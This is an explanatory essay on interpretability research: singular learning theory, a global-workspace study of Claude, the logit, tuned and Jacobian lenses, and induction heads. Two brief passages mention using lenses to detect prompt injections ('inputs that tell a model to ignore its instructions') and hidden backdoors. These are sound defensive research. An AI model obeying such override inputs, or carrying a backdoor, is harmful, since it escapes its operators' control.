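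Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) gets around this by training a model on text with a known hidden variable built in. The model's beliefs about the variable were a noisier version of an ideal observer's. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model, for groups of features arranged like a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Five of 13 candidates passed the main test, which required position within the shape to predict the next token better than any single feature. None of three random groups passed according to the text and the listed results, but one did according to a caption. Only one of the five, which seems to track grammatical person, also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model. Levinson called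 the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from processes whose hidden states are known.

### Singular learning theory and the stages of training

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory from about 2001 and set it out in a book in 2009. Classical statistics assumes that the loss rises in every direction around a model's best parameters. In a neural network it often doesn't, because many changes to the weights leave the network's behavior the same. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out how such "singular" models learn.

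The theory's main quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how much freedom the weights have near a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the coefficient and c and m are other constants. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the tolerated range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter at the bottom and gives 1/4. If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes cost almost nothing, and in that sense the model is simple.

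The coefficient matters for learning because a Bayesian learner with n examples favors the region of weights with the lowest value of

F ≈ nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the loss in that region. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a coefficient of 10, and a complicated one has 0.50 and 30. With 10,000 examples the simple solution wins, by 5,192 to 5,276. With 30,000 the complicated one wins, by 15,309 to 15,403. The learner switches abruptly at about 20,000 examples, so the theory predicts that learning can go in stages.

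Edmund Lau and colleagues made the coefficient practical for large networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Their estimator makes small random changes to the trained weights and measures how much the loss typically rises. In the same year, Zhongtian Chen and others applied it to the toy model of superposition and found that sudden changes in the arrangement of the model's features coincided with jumps in the estimate.

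Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the coefficient through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient briefly leveled off, and looked for what changed in each. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases and had begun to use token positions. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The researchers found no notable change in the fifth stage. A second transformer, trained on regression problems, also went through five stages, four of which they could interpret.

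A researcher can use the method without knowing in advance what the model will learn. Its link to the theory is looser than the formulas suggest. Watanabe's result is about a Bayesian learner that receives more data, and Hoogland and colleagues applied it to ordinary training by analogy. They also estimated the coefficient throughout training, although it is defined only at a minimum. The coefficient fell in some stages, which the usual account of the theory does not explain. They did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model.

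*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies a version of the coefficient to single attention heads, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) applies one to transformers that sort lists. Exact values remain hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier bound can be far from the known value.

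Singular learning theory only narrowly qualifies as an import from statistics. It covers many statistical models besides neural networks, including Gaussian mixtures, and its tools come from Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry. But Watanabe had neural networks in mind from the start, and research on artificial networks counts as the field's own, so a stricter reader could call the theory a rediscovery within the field.

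### Global workspace theory and what a model can report

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain why people are aware of so little of what their brains do. In his theory, specialized processors for functions such as vision and movement work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all the processors. From 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed neurons that could share information in this way and looked for signs of the workspace in the brain. One sign is ignition, a sudden switch to strong, widespread activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus.

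In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports their search for something like a global workspace in Claude. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. About 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The part of the activations built from them, which they call the J-space, accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation.

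They tested for five properties of information that people are conscious of.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask Claude to think of a sport, then swap the "soccer" direction for "rugby" | Claude names rugby |
| Deliberate control | Ask it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in successive layers |
| Internal reasoning | Swap "ant" for "spider" in a question about legs | The answer changes from 6 to 8 |
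| Flexible use | Swap "Spanish" for "French" and ask about greetings or old currencies | "Hola" becomes "Bonjour" and "peseta" becomes "franc" |
| Selectivity | Make the same swap while Claude continues a Spanish passage | It keeps writing Spanish |

The researchers had identified the J-space using only the first property, so the other four were independent tests. They also checked whether the J-space has a special role in reports. They split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

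Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors. Information spreads through the J-space in one pass from the first layer to the last, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops. The researchers found some competition for entry but could not tell whether it resembles ignition. They took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

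#### Outside reviews

Anthropic invited specialists to review the work and published their reviews as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The first review was by Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had developed the theory together. They called the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but agreed that ignition and recurrent activity were the main gaps. They added that the brain probably uses dedicated neurons for its workspace, while the J-space shares its units with everything else. Twenty-five concepts also seemed too many to them, since human working memory holds three or four. Later analyses grouped the active words into about six coherent ideas.

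Their most useful contribution was a list of tests from human experiments, some of which Anthropic then adapted for Claude. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in early J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. People similarly need conscious control to suppress an automatic response. Ambiguous inputs also produced an abrupt choice between interpretations in the later layers, which at least suggests ignition.

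Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, separated three claims in their review. They found strong evidence that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with. They saw signs but no proof that these form a single connected stream. A full workspace would also need separate modules that all receive the same information. They pointed out that the Jacobian lens selects directions with large effects on output, so the J-space's wide influence could partly result from the method used to find it.

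Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results of Anthropic's global workspace paper on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. Nanda had already expected one, for a reason unrelated to consciousness. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a model has to store the 7 somewhere, and a consistent format is efficient if many circuits need it. Nanda offered no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain and considered it the paper's least interesting claim.

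### Is a frame an import?

Without computational mechanics, researchers would have had no fractal to look for, and without singular learning theory they would have had no coefficient to estimate. Anthropic's team could have built the Jacobian lens without Baars's theory, because the lens refines an existing interpretability tool. The team took from neuroscience a list of properties to test together, and later some experimental designs.

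A frame of this kind is also harder to refute. The Mess3 prediction would have failed if the network had shown no fractal, but when Claude turned out to lack separate modules and recurrent loops, Gurnee and colleagues could keep the name and list the differences. The theory still changed which experiments they ran, and several of those could have had the opposite result. Borrowed concepts count as imports, so global workspace theory qualifies on first-grade evidence, as do the other two, though a count limited to methods and theorems would exclude global workspace theory.

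### Carriers and lags

Researchers trained in computational mechanics brought it to interpretability. Paul Riechers, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has a doctorate in theoretical physics, according to Astera Institute's *Paul Riechers*, and had published on the theory with Crutchfield. Adam Shai's background is in neuroscience, according to the podcast AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024). Singular learning theory came through specialists in neighboring subjects. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had the idea of using the coefficient to divide up training, and Susan Wei, who works in statistics, advised on estimating it. Anthropic's team worked from the published literature on the global workspace and consulted the theory's founders after writing a draft.

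Riechers and Shai could derive a detailed pattern before they looked for it, while Anthropic's team relied on Dehaene and Naccache to suggest some of the sharper tests. Training in the source field probably helped Riechers and Shai, but computational mechanics is also more mathematical than the theory Anthropic's team used. Earlier borrowings don't suggest that specialists are reliably faster. Kriegeskorte brought representational similarity analysis to deep networks within two years, but Vig and colleagues, working from Pearl's paper, needed only three. Specialists also don't always persuade others to adopt their methods. Olshausen helped bring sparse coding to transformers in 2021, but it became popular only after others took it up.

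| Theory | Source date | First use | Source lag | Opportunity lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational mechanics | 1989 | 2024 | 35 years | 7 years |
| Singular learning theory | 2001 or 2009 | 2023 | 22 or 14 years | 11 years |
| Global workspace theory | 1988 | 2026 | 38 years | 9 years |

Shai and colleagues cited a 2001 paper by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield for the theorem behind their prediction, and dating the theory from that paper would cut its source lag to 23 years. The 11-year wait for singular learning theory is counted from 2012, the starting date used for the toy model on which Chen and others first applied it. For transformers the wait was seven years, from 2017 to 2024. The nine-year figure for global workspace theory is probably too high, because the tests require a model that can follow instructions and reason silently, and the first transformers could do neither. If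 suitable models date from about 2022, the wait was four years.

None of the three has a clear uptake date yet. Most of the follow-up work on belief states has come from Shai and Riechers, their collaborators or people they supported, and the workspace paper is only five months old.

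## The logit lens, found by looking at a transformer

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's team used to look for a global workspace, refines a simpler tool called the logit lens. Logits are the scores the unembedding gives to tokens. The logit lens computes them after an earlier layer instead of the last one, to find out what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

The method became known through *interpreting GPT* (2020), a forum post by a writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist. If xₖ is the residual stream after layer k and W_U is the unembedding matrix, then

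lens(xₖ) = softmax(W_U · norm(xₖ))

where norm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before unembedding. Because the final vector is xₖ plus everything the later layers add, using the lens amounts to setting all those later additions to zero.

nostalgebraist tried it on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test text was the summary of the paper that announced GPT-3. The summary calls GPT-3 "autoregressive", a word that GPT-2 splits after "aut". At earlier layers the top guess for the rest of the word was "oreceptor", which would have made "autoreceptor", a term from neuroscience. Later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", and the later layers settled on a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The lens therefore shows the model's prediction as it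 forms, whether or not it is right.

The first few layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right type or style, and then good guesses. By the middle layers, the token the model would output usually ranked near the top.

Copying a rare word was an exception. When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the information in a form that the lens could not show. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method reveals only part of what the activations contain.

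### Why the middle layers are readable

Training never applies the unembedding to a middle layer, so it is not obvious that doing so should give sensible output. A network that did the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors arbitrarily at every layer would predict equally well, yet the lens would produce gibberish at every layer except the last.

nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why transformers don't do this. One is the residual connections: because each layer only adds to the stream, anything it leaves alone keeps its direction. To rotate the stream, a layer would have to cancel the old vector and write a new one. The other is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which makes many small changes cheaper than one large one. If a change of size 1 costs 1, then spreading it evenly over 48 layers costs 48 × (1/48)², or 1/48. The prediction therefore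 tends to form gradually, in directions that already match the unembedding.

If the stream changes gradually from the current token to the next one, as this explanation holds, the early layers should resemble the input, but through the lens they almost never did. Two readers pointed out that KL divergence, the measure used to compare layers, differs depending on whether it is taken from the input or from the output. Measured from the input, the jump after the first layer was much smaller, though still present. Rare words such as the first "plasma" also remained fairly high in the ranking, which may be how the model keeps them available for copying.

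### Was it new, and was it native?

nostalgebraist had not seen the observation made elsewhere, and explained that most other work on transformers had looked at attention. But a few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had done essentially the same thing with BERT. A reader of the forum post later found their paper and recommended citing both.

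Kao and colleagues wanted an alternative to trained probes, whose results depend on the kind of probe. They passed the hidden states from each layer of BERT through the model's output layer and recovered most of the input sentence. Given "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", layers 8 and 9 reproduced the sentence exactly, while the last layer changed "bittersweet" to "sadseet". In most of the models they tried, the middle layers recovered more than 80 percent of the tokens.

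The two methods gave different kinds of output because the models were trained on different tasks. BERT is trained to restore missing words, so its output layer predicts the token at each position, while GPT-2's predicts the next token.

Kao and colleagues doubted that residual connections were the whole explanation. The large version of BERT has the same connections as the smaller one, but its early layers were much harder to decode. Residual connections seem to make a shared set of directions likely but not certain.

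The two discoveries count as one advance, first used in January 2020. The next question is whether the idea came from outside neural network research. All 13 references in Kao and colleagues' paper concern machine learning or language processing. nostalgebraist compared the gradual refinement of a guess to Universal Transformers, an earlier network design. That comparison is only grade-five evidence, and Universal Transformers also come from within the field.

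The method has older relatives, several of which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, discuss.

| Relative | What it has in common with the logit lens | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative inference (Jastrzębski and others, 2017) | Treats each layer of a residual network as a small improvement to an estimate | It is a view of how such networks compute, not a way to read a transformer's guesses |
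| Early exit (DeeBERT, 2020) | Takes an answer from an early layer when the input is easy | It aims to save computing time, and such methods usually change the training |
| Layer-by-layer probes (Alain and Bengio, 2016) | Make a prediction from every layer | They train a new classifier for each layer |

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) also traces the iterative view of residual networks to Jastrzębski and others, and to a 2017 paper by Greff and others. All of these ideas come from research on artificial networks. The broader idea that a calculation can approach its answer in small steps is centuries old, but it is too general to pass the specificity test.

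A close match in another discipline also seems unlikely, because the lens requires a system whose final decoder is known exactly and happens to work on its intermediate states. Neuroscientists, for example, have no unembedding matrix for the brain. The logit lens is therefore a native invention. This conclusion rests on more than an absence of citations, although an overlooked paper could still overturn it.

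### The tuned lens

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens worked poorly on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Keeping the model's last layer as part of the decoder helped only somewhat. Belrose and colleagues later found failures on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model too. In more than half of those two models' layers, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

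They also measured bias, the tendency of the lens to favor certain tokens regardless of the text. In a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, the lens's average prediction at most layers differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits. A steady shift from one layer to the next could therefore come from the lens rather than from a change in the model's prediction.

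Belrose and colleagues gave two reasons for the failures. Later layers may add something that is not zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The directions that represent a feature can also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens(xₖ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Aₖxₖ + bₖ))

The matrix Aₖ translates layer k's directions into those of the last layer, and the vector bₖ supplies the missing average. Training adjusts both so that the result matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible, which requires no labeled data. Keeping the original unembedding leaves far fewer numbers to train. For the largest GPT-2, Aₖ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for layer k would have about 80 million.

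"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens on every model tested, with much less bias. The paper also checks whether the lens used the same information as the model, by removing one direction at a time from a middle layer. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A related test, but not the lens itself, borrows a way of comparing sets of proportions that the statistician John Aitchison published in 1982.

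One application was detecting prompt injections, inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Tracking how predictions changed across layers detected them perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that used a single middle layer did as well on those five and better on two others. Oskin found the tuned lens more useful for reading a network built from deliberately interpretable parts, where it revealed the computation several layers earlier than the logit lens did.

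### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues objected that the tuned lens predicts the final output well but can be a poor guide to the steps before it. They asked one of Anthropic's models a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the layers. The logit lens gave only meaningless fragments in the lower 58 percent of the layers, then "Mars" and then "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order.

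A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry measures how much one coordinate of the final vector changes when one coordinate of an earlier vector changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

Jₖ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂xₖ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(xₖ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₖxₖ))

The average includes effects on tokens the model may produce well after the current one, because t′ can be later than t. If Jₖ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

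In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda explained why derivatives give a different result from the tuned lens's fitted map. Suppose a layer holds an amount f of "France", which is 0 or 1 in ordinary text. The final vector keeps a score of f for "France", and the later layers add a score of 2 for "Paris" whenever f is above one half. Across many examples, "France" at this layer goes with "Paris" at the end, so a map fitted to those examples outputs "Paris". A tiny change in f at 0 or 1 alters the score for "France" but not the score for "Paris", so the Jacobian gives "France". This insensitivity made plain gradients misleading for image pixels, but it helps here because it excludes results the model has not yet computed.

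Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate steps, and the Jacobian lens found the most steps for every kind. On two-step questions, deleting its directions changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting either other lens's directions. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers considered desirable. In the early layers of the same model, almost all of the tuned lens's predictive advantage over the logit lens came from the constant bₖ, which is the same for every input.

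Nanda also noted that, in Gurnee and colleagues' appendix, versions of the Jacobian lens that considered only the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the tests. Most of the measured gain therefore came from including later tokens. All three lenses can only describe activations one token at a time. In one test, for example, the Jacobian lens could show "blackmail" only as "black".

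### Replications on smaller models

People who tried the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 got less favorable results. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the model's own final prediction higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did so at 22 of 23. Fitting the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

These results agree with the original paper, which ranked the Jacobian lens last at predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to reconcile with the paper because the lens is supposed to capture what a model might output later.

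*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, also found that the logit lens performed better on GPT-2 medium. It attributed this to a few directions in the averaged Jacobian that were about ten times as strong as the direct path through the residual stream and gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Jₖ reduced the problem. At layer 12, the corrected lens slightly outperformed the logit lens, scoring 0.294 against 0.275 for agreement with the model's prediction. But the correction makes the tool partly a logit lens, and some of the samples were small.

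Model size also seems to affect which lens works better. In *JLence*, a replication run on a personal computer, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens did better. At one layer, it agreed with the model's final choice 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens.

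But the prompt mattered too. Even on the smaller model, the Jacobian lens had a large advantage when the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" near the top soon afterwards, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" highly until around layer 22. *J-Space* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens gave "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

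Nanda's replication on a 27-billion-parameter model was also incomplete. The lens worked on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model was less capable. The evidence supports using the Jacobian lens to look for unspoken steps in larger models, but not replacing the logit lens everywhere. The tests on GPT-2 did not measure the recovery of unspoken steps, where the Jacobian lens's reported advantage is greatest.

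Researchers still adopted the new lens quickly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models trained to have known quirks, used it in the month of its release. By November, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) had adapted it to look for hidden backdoors. Both later lenses are best treated as extensions of the logit lens rather than separate advances.

### What made the discovery possible

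Finding the logit lens required a trained transformer with public weights. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, less than a year before the forum post, and Kao and colleagues used public copies of BERT. Each experiment took only one extra calculation per layer, so an outsider could run it. nostalgebraist also published a notebook that let readers repeat the analysis on their own text. Two groups found the method independently in the same year, which suggests that it was not hard to find once the weights were available.

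The choice of GPT-2 was lucky, because the simple formula works fairly well on it but fails on several later models. Someone who had first tried it on BLOOM would often have seen the input tokens repeated back, and might reasonably have given up on the idea.

F − E is three years, from 2017 to 2020, or two years if we count from BERT's release in 2018. Belrose and colleagues report that several groups were using the lens to interpret transformer weights by 2022, so the uptake lag was about two years.

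Because the logit lens came from no other field, the three years measure how long transformers existed before anyone examined them this way, not how long an idea took to travel between fields. Earlier public weights or more people experimenting with them might have shortened the wait, but wider reading would not have. Causal mediation analysis also reached transformers after three years, even though Pearl's paper had been available the whole time. Since the logit lens took just as long without being borrowed, at least part of that delay may have had nothing to do with the distance between fields.

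## Induction heads, found by taking small transformers apart

In 2020 nostalgebraist noticed that GPT-2 could repeat a rare word from earlier in a text, though the logit lens showed the word only in the last few layers. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism for this kind of copying in much smaller transformers they had trained, with at most two layers and no MLPs. They multiplied out the weight matrices to express the output as a sum over separate paths from input tokens to predictions.

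Chris Olah, who led the project, discovered that some attention heads in the second layer complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head raises the score of B. The team named these heads induction heads, by analogy with inductive reasoning. They tested them on texts including the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the surname "Dursley" takes up several tokens. Once the name has appeared, an induction head can predict its later tokens from the first one.

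### Two heads in two layers

In the first layer, each key that an attention head matches against its query holds information only about one token and its position. When A appears again, the head should attend to B, but B's key doesn't indicate that A came before it. No single layer of ordinary attention can solve this problem, however many heads it has.

Two attention heads in successive layers can find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that earlier token's identity into the current token's residual stream. The induction head in the second layer builds its keys from the copied identities. In the sequence A B C A, its query at the last A matches the key at B, because B follows an A.

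| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing | No |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | Yes |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | No |
| 4 | A | "C came before" | No |

The head therefore attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which is B. It can match on one token and copy another because separate matrices determine where a head attends and what it carries over.

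Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. In Q-composition it goes into the queries, and in V-composition into the values. Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, while V-composition changes what it carries, so that the pair acts like one additional head. V-composition had little effect in the two-layer model they analyzed.

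Some models build induction heads with Q-composition instead. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported signs of this in GPT-2. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This works only if the residual stream contains positions, which it did in GPT-2 but not in the models the team had trained.

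Models with one layer also copy, but more crudely. In the one-layer model Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied tokens to places where they were generally plausible. Such a head links an earlier token to the current one and, separately, to the next one, so if it learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises the score of "keep … in bay".

An induction head applies the same rule to any token, so it should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. Researchers now use a version of this test to identify induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) presents a model with N = 1,000 tokens followed by the same 1,000 again, and gives each head the score

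I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when it is at position i. Position i − N + 1 comes just after the earlier copy of the current token, so a perfect induction head scores 1.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. A matrix that copies tokens, or matches them with themselves, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads' matrices did. They later found a software error in their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head, but showed that two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model was somewhat more complex than they had first reported.

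### An abrupt change during training

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. Olsson and colleagues asked how much of it comes from induction heads. They analyzed 34 transformers, some with only one layer and the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, at many points in training. They measured in-context learning as

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

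A lower score means the model gains more from the extra context. In models with at least two layers, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve. None of this happened in ordinary one-layer models.

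The models also became better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Models might, for example, learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix neighboring keys:

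kⱼ ← s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. The mixture gives each key information about the preceding token, which normally requires a previous-token head. As the researchers predicted, one-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from removing heads, which the researchers did more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, induction heads clearly contributed, but the researchers were less sure that these heads accounted for most in-context learning, because removing a head can also disrupt the MLPs that depend on it. They did not run these tests on the full-scale models, partly because of the cost. The evidence that induction heads account for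 most in-context learning in those models was mainly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching place in a sentence's translation. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. These few examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they can't show how much of in-context learning the heads account for.

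Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described a replication in a comment published with the paper. Redwood's researchers replaced the heads' attention in two-layer models with simple rules. Removing a head lowers a model's performance, and they measured how much of that loss each rule restored. For the previous-token head, a rule of always attending to the previous token restored 99 percent. For the induction head, the basic rule restored about 65 percent and matching two preceding tokens added another 10, so even in a two-layer model the simple account leaves out part of what an induction head does.

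### How much do induction heads explain?

"In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues noted the difference and chose the broader meaning, but many later researchers took induction heads to be the main explanation of few-shot learning too. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested that explanation on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

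A later study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had described in 2023. The output of a function-vector head encodes a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding these outputs to the residual stream can make a model do the task even when the examples in its prompt are useless.

Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both. But the scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads also removed some heads that partly encoded tasks. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage to few-shot learning as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

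This result corrects a common reading of the 2022 paper more than it contradicts the paper's measurements. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens instead, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as models grew.

Induction heads may also contribute indirectly. In the Pythia family of models, they appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that models need induction heads to learn the more complex function-vector heads, but did not test what happens if a model can't form induction heads during training.

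The two kinds of head may not be sharply distinct. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and argues that their output can count as a function vector.

The importance of induction heads also depends on the task and the model. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing just the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three small models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer had at least as large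 an effect, so copying evidently depends on more than the heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning than induction heads did. But in the two unusual models, removing induction heads did more damage at later positions in the text, and eventually more than removing function-vector heads. The best current interpretation is that induction heads explain most in-context learning in very small models, while in larger ones they help the model use long texts but contribute little directly to few-shot learning.

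### A known function and an unknown mechanism

The idea of copying from context predates 2021. In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and others introduced pointer networks, which produce output by choosing positions in the input. In 2016 Jiatao Gu and others published CopyNet, which could reproduce whole phrases. At each step it found where the input contained the word it had just written, which helped it continue to the word that followed.

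The neural cache, from Edouard Grave and others in the same year, worked even more like an induction head. It saved each hidden state of a language model along with the word that followed. To predict the next word, it compared the current state with the saved ones and raised the scores of words that had followed similar states. All three designs come from research on artificial networks, so none of them would make induction heads a borrowing from another field.

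Data compression, a separate field, has a method that closely resembles induction heads. In 1984 John Cleary and Ian Witten published prediction by partial matching, which counts the symbols that have followed each recent string and uses the counts to predict the next symbol. After "A B … A", it favors B. It tries longer matches before shorter ones, much as some induction heads match several preceding tokens.

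Olsson and colleagues' paper has 51 references, none of them to pointer networks, CopyNet, the neural cache, compression or human memory. The nearest are a 2014 paper on translation and a 2015 paper on speech recognition, in which attention falls on the word or sound that the network is about to translate or transcribe. Olsson and colleagues cited these as similar in retrospect, which is grade-five evidence and points to work within the field. They also compared induction heads to nearest-neighbor search, a standard statistical technique, but used the comparison to describe what they had found rather than how they found it.

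Induction heads are a native invention, not a convergent reinvention of Cleary and Witten's method, because Olsson and Elhage's team discovered a circuit rather than proposing a new way to predict text. They found that ordinary training produces this circuit, and worked out how its two heads fit together. Nobody had designed it, and compression has no counterpart to it. Superposition was a mixed case because the researchers themselves proposed the old idea as a hypothesis about networks.

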